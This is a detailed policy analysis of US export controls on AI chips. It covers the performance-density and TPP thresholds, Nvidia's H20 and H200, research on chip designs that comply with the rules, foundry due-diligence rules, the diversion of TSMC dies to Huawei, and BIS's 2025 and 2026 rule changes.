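In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20 without changing the density formula, by telling Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia warned investors that it might have to write off up to $5.5 billion in inventory and orders. TPP and density don't measure memory bandwidth or chip-to-chip bandwidth, but according to Nvidia, the licence requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20 on either one or on a combination of the two.

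The stated reason was the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. An editor's note to IFP's article links Nvidia's disclosure to older restrictions on exports for supercomputers, which apply even to chips that otherwise need no licence. Each H20 performs 44 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, so about 4,550 of them, a modest cluster for a large internet company, reach the supercomputer threshold of 200,000 trillion. Reaching the separate threshold for 64-bit numbers would take 100,000 H20s, because Nvidia cut the chip's 64-bit performance to 1 trillion operations per second.

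The halt lasted three months. In July 2025, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, the government began to issue licences after Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. But by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and few of the licensed chips were sold.

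In January 2026, BIS opened case-by-case review to a much stronger chip, Nvidia's H200. According to a separate IFP report, the H200 has the same single logic die as the H100 but more and newer memory. Its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the policy change shrinks the gap between Nvidia's best controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold, although the H200 still needs a licence.

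Few H200s have reached China. In July 2026, the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. On 18 November, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China.

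The H20, with a TPP of 2368 and a density of 2.9, is still outside 3A090. The 2025 licence requirement came from an instruction to Nvidia rather than from 3A090 itself. The rule of 19 November 2026 covers only products that are already on the control list, so a data centre outside China could apparently rent any number of H20s to Chinese customers without triggering the new requirement, unless BIS has said otherwise in a letter to the companies involved.

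### Ning and Wentzlaff's search for better compliant chips

Nvidia adapted dies it already had, but a company starting from scratch could choose every part of the design to suit the rules. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) investigates how much such a company would gain. The two Princeton researchers, who had also worked on the 2023 simulator, presented the study at ISCA, a leading computer architecture conference. They describe it as the first study of these rules' effects on chip design and their economic side effects.

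They first worked out which design parameters the rules restrict. In practice, a limit on TPP caps the number of arithmetic circuits multiplied by their clock speed, and the density limit adds a minimum die area. Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule restricts cache size or the speed of the attached memory, so designers can improve both.

Ning and Wentzlaff then varied the free parameters of permitted designs and compared how the resulting chips would perform in the two phases of inference (the running of trained language models), prefill and decoding. Compared with an already restricted baseline chip, the best designs were 4 percent better at prefill and 27 percent better at decoding.

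The difference between the two results is what one would expect from the H20, because the rules cap arithmetic but not memory. Clever design can therefore recover very little in prefill, which depends on arithmetic, but more in decoding, which depends on memory. The two gains would combine to about 14 percent for a service that spent half its time in each phase on the baseline chip, and about 24 percent for one that spent 90 percent of its time decoding.

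These gains are measured against a restricted chip, so they can't be compared with the SemiAnalysis figure of 20 percent over the H100. They also don't cover training, where the arithmetic limit should constrain performance much as it does in prefill. But they do suggest that designers who optimise for decoding within the rules will keep producing chips like the H20.

Complying with a density limit can require a larger die. Ning (2025) says in the abstract of his talk *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability* that existing policies make chips more expensive to manufacture. In his doctoral thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), he calls the regulations counterintuitive for chip designers, who normally try to make a die as small as they can because area is a good proxy for manufacturing cost. Under a density limit, shrinking the die can turn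 an uncontrolled chip into a controlled one.

Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2368 and a die area of 814 mm². At the H100's performance density of 19.4, the same TPP would need about 122 mm². By a standard approximation, a 300 mm wafer has room for about 520 dies of the smaller size or about 63 of the larger, before losses to defects.

This overstates the waste in two ways. First, high-bandwidth memory has to sit right beside the logic die, and a 122 mm² die has short edges, so the small version couldn't have connected to nearly as much memory. The large die that the density rule requires makes the H20's 4000 GB/s of memory bandwidth possible. Second, because so little of an H20 has to work at full speed, Nvidia could in principle use dies with too many defects to sell as H100s.

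Still, a good die used in an H20 can't be used in an H100. The H20 also uses CoWoS, the TSMC packaging process that joins logic dies to high-bandwidth memory, which was in short supply at the time. When Patel and colleagues learned of the H20, they dropped their forecast that CoWoS capacity would catch up with demand by the middle of 2024. The density limit therefore also hurt buyers in countries it was never aimed at. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and the study's proposals are mainly meant to reduce externalities.

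Ning and Wentzlaff propose an "architecture-first" approach, in which regulators limit specific features of a chip's design as well as its theoretical speed. They tested how well different measures predict performance on real work and found that chips with the same TPP can perform very differently. Adding the right architectural limits made the spread of results up to 42.4 times narrower than limiting theoretical performance alone.

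The V100, L20 and H20 have similar TPPs (2000, 1912 and 2368), so a limit on TPP barely distinguishes them. Running a 20 GB model, which fits on all three (the V100 in its 32 GB version), the V100 could generate about 45 tokens per second for a single user at peak memory bandwidth, the L20 about 43 and the H20 about 200. A rule that also included memory bandwidth would separate the H20 from the other two. However, the figure of 42.4 is the best case among the combinations tried, and a measure that predicts decoding well may be a poor guide to training.

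Ning and Wentzlaff also show how regulators could use architecture, rather than marketing, to decide what counts as a data-centre chip. Regulators could specify features that make a chip good for games but inherently limited at AI, so a buyer would gain little by putting such cards in a server room.

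## How well die area stands in for capability

The density formula uses die area as a stand-in for how advanced a chip is, which is harder to measure. The reasoning, according to CSET, is that better designs and newer manufacturing processes let a chip do more operations per second on less silicon, and that such chips usually use less energy and make it cheaper to train large models. If that is right, a density limit makes computing more expensive for restricted buyers, even though they can order as many permitted chips as they like.

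### Density, energy and cost

The table compares density with energy efficiency, calculated as each chip's TPP divided by the maximum power in its published specifications.

| Chip | Performance density | TPP per watt |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2.45 | 6.7 |
| H20 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| A100 | 6.04 | 12.5 |
| L4 | 6.6 | 26.9 |
| H100 | 19.4 | 22.6 |
| B300 | 35 | 50.9 |

Denser chips are generally more efficient, but the relationship is loose. The L4 has a third of the H100's density but does more arithmetic per watt, partly because it has slow, low-power memory and no NVLink. The trend is clearer over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance per watt of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every 1.6 years between 2007 and 2025. Across the 68 chips for which they found a launch price, 16-bit performance per dollar grew by about 41 percent a year.

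Density is more directly related to cost. The price of a unit of TPP equals the price of a square millimetre divided by the density, so if two chips cost the same per square millimetre, the one with a third of the density costs three times as much per operation. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300 fits this well. It puts the Huawei chip at $20,000 and the B300 at $40,000, which is about $25 per square millimetre for both. The B300 has about 3.5 times the density, and Epoch AI calculates that it delivers about 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar. (Huawei has published no authoritative price, so this is an illustration more than a measurement.)

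A chip just under the density limit of 3.2 needs about 11 times as much silicon per unit of TPP as a B300, and one just under 1.6 needs about 22 times as much. The cost difference is smaller if the compliant chip is made on an older process, since a 12 nm wafer costs roughly half as much as a 5 nm wafer.

Buyers using H20s to match the TPP of a thousand H800s would have paid about $167 million instead of $35 million at the server prices of the time, and the chips could have drawn up to 2.7 megawatts instead of 0.7.

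The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* expresses more doubt that efficiency matters much to the total cost. It calls the performance per watt of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 "pretty bad" but suggests that the total cost "might not be all that different" from that of Nvidia's system. This is a guess about a system whose chip has a performance density of about 9.4, well above the limit, so it is weak evidence about the cost of computing with chips that comply.

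### Process, design and number format

One objection is that performance density can rise either because a chip's maker fits more transistors into each square millimetre or because each transistor contributes more to the performance score, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them. Nvidia's published transistor counts make it possible to separate the two. Multiplying the last two columns and dividing by 1000 gives the performance density.

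| Chip | Performance density | Million transistors per mm² | TPP per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2.45 | 26 | 95 |
| A100 | 6.04 | 66 | 92 |
| H100 | 19.4 | 98 | 198 |
| B200 | 22.5 | 130 | 173 |
| B300 | 35 | 130 | 269 |

The A100 has a higher performance density than the V100 entirely because its transistors are packed more tightly. The H100's lead over the A100 comes more from design. It has 1.5 times as many transistors per square millimetre, but each transistor contributes more than twice as much to the score. The B200 and the B300 have the same number of transistors.

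*Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison because two of its research designs, Occamy and Ramora, use the same 12 nm process. Occamy performs 10.5 billion 64-bit operations per second per square millimetre of computing circuitry. Ramora, the later design, performs 14.9 billion, a gain of 42 percent without a better process.

The B300's gain comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, halving the bit length usually doubles a chip's speed, which leaves TPP unchanged, but the B300 is an exception. It performs 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, 3.1 times as many. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits, and the higher figure counts. (The earlier estimate of 60,000 assumes a slightly higher 4-bit speed.) Nvidia made room for the extra 4-bit circuits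 partly by cutting back the 64-bit ones. The B300 is no faster than the B200 on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, but its performance density is 56 percent higher.

A change like this could move a chip into a stricter tier. Nvidia's L40 is in the notification tier, with a density of 4.8. If Nvidia added 4-bit circuits that were faster than the chip's 8-bit circuits by the same factor, its TPP would rise from about 2900 to about 4500 and its density to 7.4. The chip would then be in the licence tier, although a customer who used only 8-bit numbers would see no speedup.

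The best defense of a measure that mixes process and design is that the rule is about what a chip can do. A buyer benefits as much from a better circuit as from a smaller transistor, so there is no obvious reason to control one and ignore the other. Mixing the two makes density a poor measure of how advanced the factory is, but BIS regulates factories separately.

Multiplying by the bit length removes most of the effect of shorter number formats on measured performance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in 2024 that the company's chips had become 1000 times as fast at AI in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that he compared 19 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers with 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, and that the second figure also assumed sparse matrices. Calculating TPP from the same two figures gives an increase of about 130-fold. The remaining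 effect is limited because designers can't keep shortening numbers that are already only 4 bits long. Shorter formats are also useful in practice, and DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit multiplications.

### Memory and chip-to-chip bandwidth

Chips with the same density can differ greatly in how fast they move data. The H100, H200 and H800 share a logic die, so each has a TPP of about 15,832 and a density of 19.4. But the H800's connections to other chips are less than half as fast as the H100's, and the H200 reads its memory 43 percent faster than the H100. IFP notes that the H200 has six stacks of a newer kind of high-bandwidth memory, while the H100 has five stacks. An H200 could generate a token in about 14.6 milliseconds with the 70 GB model used to compare the H20 and the H100, compared with 20.9 for an H100.

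Huawei's Ascend 950 is a more extreme case. Epoch AI reports that its two versions have the same compute die but different memory, which the 950PR reads at 1.6 terabytes per second and the 950DT at 4. Generating a token with the same 70 GB model would take at least 44 milliseconds on the 950PR and 17.5 on the 950DT, yet both have a performance density of about 10.

The B300 delivers 3.4 times as many operations per dollar as the 950DT, but Epoch AI estimates that both chips provide about 0.2 GB/s of memory bandwidth per dollar. For a company that mainly generates text for a few users at a time, the less dense 950DT could be just as good value.

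Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the controls leave out memory size and bandwidth, even though both are particularly relevant to AI. In Ning and Wentzlaff's simulations, chips with the same TPP performed very differently, which supports this criticism.

The measure can be defended on the grounds that the 2023 rule's stated aim was to restrict the training of leading models, and training usually depends more on arithmetic than text generation does. BIS also regulates memory through its control on separately sold high-bandwidth memory and the bandwidth limit in its January 2026 licensing policy.

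This defence was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Reasoning models have made text generation a larger part of important AI work, and companies have also used low-density chips for training. Gupta (2024) reports that Tencent released a large language model and stated in its documentation that it had trained the model on H20s. The documentation doesn't show how much more the training cost than it would have on H100s, so it isn't evidence that the limit had no effect.

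### Cache and other silicon that does no arithmetic

The density calculation counts cache and arithmetic circuits alike, which favours designs with a lot of cache. Cache and connections can take up much of a die. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* lists 737 mm² of computing circuitry for Nvidia's B200, out of 1,600 mm².

How two designs compare can depend on which area is counted. The same paper proposes a chip called Ogopogo, which would use an older 7 nm process and have 251 mm² of computing circuitry on 448 mm² of silicon. Its performance density on 64-bit numbers is 24 percent lower than the B200's if only computing circuitry is counted, but only 8 percent lower if whole dies are counted, as BIS does. The gap narrows because computing circuitry takes up a smaller share of the B200's silicon than of Ogopogo's.

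AMD's MI300X, a finished product, also has a low performance density for its capability. It has about a third more TPP than the H100 and faster memory, but its density of 8.7 is less than half the H100's.

A designer could exploit this. At the H100's density, a chip with a TPP of 2300 would take up about 118 mm². To fall outside both control tiers, it would need more than 719 mm², leaving about 600 mm² to fill. AMD's first separate cache die held 64 MB on 41 mm². At that rate, 600 mm² would hold more than 900 MB of cache, about 18 times as much as an H100 has. The uncontrolled chip could then keep a small language model entirely on the die.

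The reply is partly that the area of a whole die is much easier to check than the area of its computing circuits. The additional cache also raises the maker's cost per chip, because each wafer yields fewer chips. But unlike blank silicon, cache makes the chip better at some tasks, so the buyer gets some benefit for the added cost.

### Small, efficient chips

The density limit can restrict a small, efficient chip, such as the L4, more than a large, slow one, such as the H20. In *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to open the notification procedure to small, dense chips. It argued that by exempting products not meant for data centres, BIS had accepted that chips with a TPP below 4800 were less powerful.

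The RTX 4070, a gaming card, is a good example of the association's point. It uses the same die as the L4 and has a TPP of about 1860 and a density of about 6.3, compared with 1940 and 6.6 for the L4. It has half the L4's memory but more memory bandwidth, at 504 GB/s against 300 GB/s. The L4 is in the licence tier, while the RTX 4070 is exempt because it is made for the gaming market.

BIS answers that buyers can combine small data-centre chips to match a restricted one. The strength of this argument depends on the cost of combining them. IFP estimates that using single-die B30As instead of B300s would add only about 20 percent to the cost of a training cluster, which would deter few buyers. But the B30A was to have half the B300's memory bandwidth along with half its arithmetic performance, while the L4 has neither fast memory nor fast connections. The argument therefore justifies controlling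 small chips that have both, but it is weak for the L4.

### Fixed thresholds and faster chips

BIS set the density limit at 5.92, just below the density of the A100, which was already three years old. It hasn't changed the thresholds since, although newer chips have come out. The next table uses published performance figures and die areas. Nvidia hasn't published the B300's die area, so the table uses the area of the B200, which has the same number of transistors, as an estimate.

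| Chip | Year | TPP | Area | Density | Multiple of 5.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 2000 | 815 mm² | 2.45 | 0.4 |
| A100 | 2020 | 4992 | 826 mm² | 6.04 | 1.0 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 3.3 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 1600 mm² | 22.5 | 3.8 |
| B300 | 2025 | 56,000 | 1600 mm² | 35 | 5.9 |

Performance density rose about 14-fold in the eight years from the V100 to the B300, doubling about every two years. TPP grew faster, partly because Nvidia doubled the amount of silicon in a package.

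Performance density has also risen in Nvidia's smaller data-centre cards. The T4 of 2018 has a density of about 1.9, and the A10 of 2021 reaches 3.18, just under the notification limit. The L40 is below 5.92, at 4.8, but several newer cards are above it: the L4 is at 6.6, the L40S at 9.6 and the RTX PRO 6000 Server of 2025 at about 10.7. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared their whole dataset with the rules and found that no chip released before 2019 was controlled, while most of those from 2020 onwards were.

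The density test was meant to separate new chips from old ones. It still does, but the dividing line is around 2020, so most new data-centre chips are above it unless their makers deliberately keep their density down. For a new design of ordinary density, whether it is controlled therefore depends only on whether its TPP reaches 1600. At the B300's density, that takes only about 46 mm² of silicon.

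Whether keeping the limit fixed is a fault depends on the aim of the controls. If the aim is to keep Chinese companies below a fixed level of computing power, there is no reason to raise the limit when Nvidia's chips improve. If the aim is to keep them a certain distance behind, or to control only chips near the frontier, a limit based on a 2020 product becomes stricter each year than the aim requires.

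Gaming chips have become denser too, and many now exceed a performance density of 5.92. BIS exempted them from the density test instead of giving them a higher limit, which they would probably have exceeded eventually. More of them may still exceed the TPP limit of 4800, as the RTX 4090 already does.

### What industry and researchers have said

In the 2023 rule, BIS asked for comments on how to refine the parameters in 3A090 so that it covered only chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems. The Semiconductor Industry Association suggested discussing more specific technical parameters in the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, through which industry advises BIS, but didn't propose a replacement for density. The association also asked for an exemption for mass-market chips, which anyone can buy from a shop's stock and install without much help.

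The association also warned that controlling lower-performance chips could backfire, because Chinese suppliers would have a larger market and more reason to invest if US companies couldn't sell them. This economic forecast comes from a group whose members lose sales under the rule, and its comments don't estimate the effect for chips with performance scores between 1600 and 4800.

Three months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR* (2024) repeated the request for a mass-market exemption and called on BIS to adjust its parameters, or remove controls, as technology and markets change. BIS kept the same density thresholds when it reprinted the entry in February 2025.

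In another filing, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) showed how quickly fixed limits can become outdated. It said the TPP of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years, and that those members expected it to double or triple again in future products. The filing isn't direct evidence about density, because it concerned a yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP per customer in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since repealed. That allowance would have covered about 1,700 H100s but only 480 B300s. A fourfold rise is also faster than the long-run trend Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for 16-bit performance across Nvidia's data-centre chips, which amounts to an increase of about 2.6 times every two years.

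Gupta, the harshest critic among researchers, calls limiting chips by performance thresholds "deeply flawed". The main example is the H20, which has more memory than the usual H100. This criticism is fair, since the measure leaves out memory. But Gupta also puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, when it has only about 15 percent of the H100's performance in matrix arithmetic, which the thresholds limit.

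*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the US criteria, including density, to define the chips that a treaty on AI might cover. This is a weak endorsement at most, because the paper adopts the criteria "for the sake of simplicity" and leaves a full analysis of what counts as an AI chip to future work. It also warns that the definition could fail if developers learned to train large models on pooled gaming cards, which the density test doesn't cover. As a safeguard, it proposes relying on whistleblowers or intelligence agencies, who would probably notice pooling on a large scale.

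## How chip factories check a design they cannot test

Calculating performance density takes two numbers, total processing performance (TPP) and die area, and few people outside the company that designed a chip have both. Buyers can find the performance figures in a data sheet, but CSET found that the die area is often missing. A factory knows the die area because it prints the dies, but it doesn't know the TPP.

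Nvidia, AMD and many other chip designers own no factories, so they send their designs to a contract manufacturer such as TSMC. When the manufacturer ships dies to a customer or a packaging company in another country, it is the exporter and must decide whether the dies need an export licence.

### What a layout file reveals

The customer sends its design as a layout file, which describes the shapes to print on each layer of the wafer. Software can measure the die's area from this file. It can also count the transistors, because one forms wherever a gate crosses a strip of active silicon.

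TPP is much harder to derive. Someone would have to work out which of the billions of transistors form multipliers, how many bits each multiplier handles and how many can run at once. They would also need the clock speed, which isn't in the file and depends partly on the chip's voltage and cooling. Even then, the designer may later switch off part of the chip, which would lower its TPP. Nvidia builds the controlled H100 and the uncontrolled H20 on the same die, so the shapes on the die don't show which product it will become.

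CSET reported in 2023 that factories lacked the technology to screen layout files for TPP and density, and relied mainly on what their customers told them. A factory's contract with its customer may also forbid it to analyse confidential parts of the design (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### The 50-billion-transistor red flag

BIS's October 2023 rule gave factories a warning sign that didn't depend on the customer's figures. If a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the factory had to investigate the product's purpose and destination. A factory that could not resolve its doubts was supposed to ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence. Factories had good reason to take this seriously because, as CSET notes, a company is liable if it knows a violation is likely, and the law treats one employee's knowledge as the whole company's.

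The A100, with 54 billion transistors and HBM, would raise the flag. The L4's density puts it in the licence tier, but it would not raise the flag because it has about 36 billion transistors and no HBM. BIS acknowledged in January 2025 that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the 3A090 limits, and that the flag did not help factories with them. It also described how a customer could get around the flag by ordering a die with just under 50 billion transistors, then paying a separate packaging company to build it into a product that exceeded the limits.

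### The dies that reached Huawei

By then, TSMC had already been badly misled. Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020, but in October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made a compute die used in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in a 2026 letter to BIS that the Chinese design company Sophgo ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if they were for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. He wrote that the wafers were worth roughly $500 million, that the dies numbered in the millions, and that TSMC faced a potential penalty of $1 billion. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

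Stricter thresholds would not have prevented this. The 910C has two of these dies and a TPP of about 12,500, so each die accounts for about 6,250, well above the 4,800 threshold. The die already required a licence, but TSMC had no reliable way to find that out.

The red flag might not have helped either. Huawei hasn't published a transistor count, but at the A100's density of 66 million transistors per square millimetre, a 665 mm² die would have about 44 billion. A factory that saw only one die would have counted fewer than 50 billion transistors, even though the 910C's two dies would have about 88 billion together.

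### The presumption of January 2025

In January 2025, BIS shifted the burden of proof by requiring chip factories and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip is in the licence tier and meant for data centres. A logic chip counts as advanced if it is made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or has non-planar transistors, so the presumption covers phone processors as well as AI accelerators. Others, such as distributors selling finished chips, don't have to make this presumption.

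The original rule provided three ways to overcome the presumption:

- A designer with approved or authorised status attests to the chip's TPP and performance density, and the figures put it outside the licence tier.
- The factory packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and attests to the same limit.

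Only the designer's attestation uses performance density. BIS wanted the other two to use measures that someone other than the designer could verify. A factory knows which process it used, and it can determine the transistor count with the packaging company.

BIS started with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Boeing, and 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC and Samsung. Designers could temporarily hold authorised status instead if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, and neither they nor their ultimate parent was located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Authorised designers must fill in a vetting form and give details of their business to the factory, which reports them to BIS every quarter.

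The designer's word still matters for chips like the H20. Its die has 80 billion transistors, including those in circuits that Nvidia has slowed or disabled. That is too many for a factory to clear the chip by counting transistors, but Nvidia can clear it by attesting to a TPP of 2368 and a performance density of 2.9.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for shipments completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The text that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reprinted in February 2025 has no figure for 2028. Read literally, it returns the limit to 30 billion for that year, which BIS almost certainly did not intend. Another paragraph has the comparison backwards, under which factories would presume that packages *below* 30 billion transistors are in the licence tier. BIS's explanation of the rule uses "exceeding" at that point,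 so this looks like a drafting error.

### From die area to transistor count

BIS lets a factory estimate the count with a simple formula:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

Transistor density here means the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, not the number that the designer actually put there. Commonly cited estimates are about 91 million for TSMC's 7 nm process and 138 million for its 5 nm process. A die therefore reaches 30 billion transistors at these areas:

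- 7 nm: 30,000 million ÷ 91 million = about 330 mm²
- 5 nm: 30,000 million ÷ 138 million = about 217 mm²

In real chips, cache, connections and wiring are packed less tightly than the maximum, so a count from the layout file, which BIS also accepts, is lower. The table shows the difference for two real chips, the A100 (7 nm) and the H100 (5 nm-class).

| Basis of the count | Million transistors per mm² | Area at 30 billion | Area at 35 billion | Area at 40 billion |
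|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm, maximum for the process | 91 | 330 mm² | 385 mm² | 440 mm² |
| 7 nm, packed like the A100 | 66 | 455 mm² | 530 mm² | 606 mm² |
| 5 nm, maximum for the process | 138 | 217 mm² | 254 mm² | 290 mm² |
| 5 nm, packed like the H100 | 98 | 306 mm² | 357 mm² | 408 mm² |

Counting from the layout file raises the permitted area by about 40 percent. The formula's result also depends on whose density estimate the factory uses. Some older estimates for the 5 nm process are around 171 million transistors per square millimetre, which would lower the permitted area to about 175 mm².

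### Dies that share a package

The limit of 30 billion applies to the total transistor count of the advanced logic dies in the final package. Suppose a customer orders a 200 mm² die on a 7 nm process. The formula gives 18.2 billion transistors, which is well under the limit. If a packaging company then joins two of these dies, the total is 36.4 billion and the package exceeds the limit.

The dies can also come from different processes. A package with 150 mm² of 5 nm silicon (20.7 billion transistors) and 100 mm² of 7 nm silicon (9.1 billion) has 29.8 billion transistors in total and just passes.

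Packaging identical dies together doesn't change their performance density, so density can't be used to tell how many dies a package will contain. The transistor count, like TPP, grows with each die added. But a factory that ships bare dies doesn't control how they are packaged, so BIS accepts a transistor count only from the company that packages them.

This would have made the Huawei dies much harder to obtain. A single 665 mm² die has about 61 billion transistors by the formula, or 44 billion at the A100's density, both over 30 billion. Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have become an approved or authorised designer, so TSMC would have needed a licence.

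### Small, dense chips can pass the count

BIS introduced performance density to catch small chips, but a transistor limit works best against large ones. A quarter of an H100 is in the licence tier because of its density, yet with about 20 billion transistors it is well under the transistor limit. A ninth of an H100, with about 9 billion, is also well under it.

Even a chip over the main TPP limit can have few enough transistors to pass. The H100 has a TPP of about 198 per billion transistors, so a smaller chip of the same design with 29 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5700. BIS argued that a package under the transistor limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That is probably true of ordinary orders, but an evader who knows the limit can design a chip to stay under it.

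Such a chip would still legally need a licence for China, because overcoming the presumption doesn't change the chip's actual classification, but the factory would have no measurement it could use to detect the problem. For small chips, the check depends on the customer's honesty, much as it did before 2025.

### Objections from industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) raised several practical problems, including the timing of attestations. If the designer has neither approved nor authorised status, the factory needs the packaging company's attestation before it ships the dies. The association said the packaging company cannot make an accurate attestation at that point, because it has only a plan for the final product. It asked BIS to drop the requirement when the recipient is an approved packaging company.

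It also asked BIS to exclude dummy transistors, which have no electrical function but help the factory etch and polish the wafer evenly. BIS tells factories to count "both active and passive" transistors in the layout file, which could include dummy transistors. Whether they count could decide the result for a die with close to 30 billion transistors.

The association also asked for an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used for training AI. The H100's figures suggest that such a chip could still reach the licence tier, since 10 billion transistors of that design give a TPP of about 1980 at a performance density of 19.4. The association offered to restrict the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as fast die-to-die connections. That would keep the chips most useful for building a large AI system under the presumption,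 but a small chip without these features could be exempt and still be dense enough for the licence tier.

The case for relief is stronger for prototypes. Several customers often share one wafer to test their designs, and each receives a few hundred dies. The association suggested an exemption of up to 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer, too few to build a large training cluster.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, notes that the rule can also block a chip far below the performance limits if nobody with the right status will vouch for it. It advised Chinese designers, who could not get that status themselves, to use approved packaging companies outside China.

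### The narrower routes of November 2026

For more than a year, it was unclear whether the presumption still had legal force. The worldwide licence requirement behind it had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Moolenaar wrote in August 2026 that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other factories had kept following the factory rule, but he asked BIS to confirm that they were required to.

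BIS did so in effect on 19 November, when it amended the presumption in the same rule that set the new data-centre threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the change concerns designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and depends on where they or their ultimate parents are based. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article for the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, gives the details. Neither the factory's nor the packaging company's transistor count can now clear a chip if its designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in one of these places:

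- an arms-embargoed country, such as China or Russia
- another country that BIS lists for national-security or missile-technology concerns
- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil

The only option left for these designers is an attestation from a designer with approved or authorised status. The target is described as Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia that keep each chip's transistor count below the limit and have the chips made in South Korea or Taiwan. Small, dense chips could evade the controls this way.

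Under the criteria BIS published in 2025, a Singaporean designer can't be authorised but can apply for approval, provided that it has no parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A Chinese designer can do neither, which closes the route that CSIS recommended to Chinese companies. A factory would apparently need a licence to ship them even a modest 16 nm chip unrelated to AI. 이 expects South Korean factories and packaging companies to lose business, because small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor test.

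A shell company with a hidden Chinese owner could still set up in a country that isn't on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires factories to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, but a layout file doesn't show this either.

### The deadline for designers

Authorised designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approved status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and the bureau more time to process applications. The bureau's summary of the November rule includes no further change.

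After that date, a designer that meets the criteria keeps its authorised status only if it has applied, and only for 180 days. Under the control entry, the 180 days run from the day the designer applies, so one that applies on 31 December would be authorised until 29 June 2027. On a literal reading, a designer that applied in May 2026 would lose its status as soon as the deadline passed, unless BIS had approved it by then. However, BIS's summary of the extension suggests that the 180 days begin after the deadline. An early applicant still waiting for a decision would benefit from asking BIS which reading it applies, because without authorised or approved status, its factory would have to rely on a transistor count.

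## Measures that could replace or supplement density

Any alternative to density can be judged by whether it covers a chip split into parts, whether an outsider can measure it, and what a designer would change to escape it. Density covers the parts of a split chip until each part's TPP falls below 1600. Outsiders often can't calculate density because they don't know the die area, and a designer can escape it by adding silicon.

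### The January 2026 review rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already uses two other measures to decide which licence applications for China and Macau get case-by-case review. A chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule sets no limit on density or die area. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,918, the same as the MI300X, so officials probably chose the 21,000 limit to include it.

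The H200 has a density of 19.4, more than three times the licence-tier figure of 5.92, but that has no effect on how BIS reviews an application to sell it to China. The small L4 needs a licence only because its density is 6.6, and BIS reviews it under the same policy as the H200, which has eight times the TPP. Density can still determine whether a chip needs a licence, but it no longer separates chips that BIS might approve from those it will presumably refuse.

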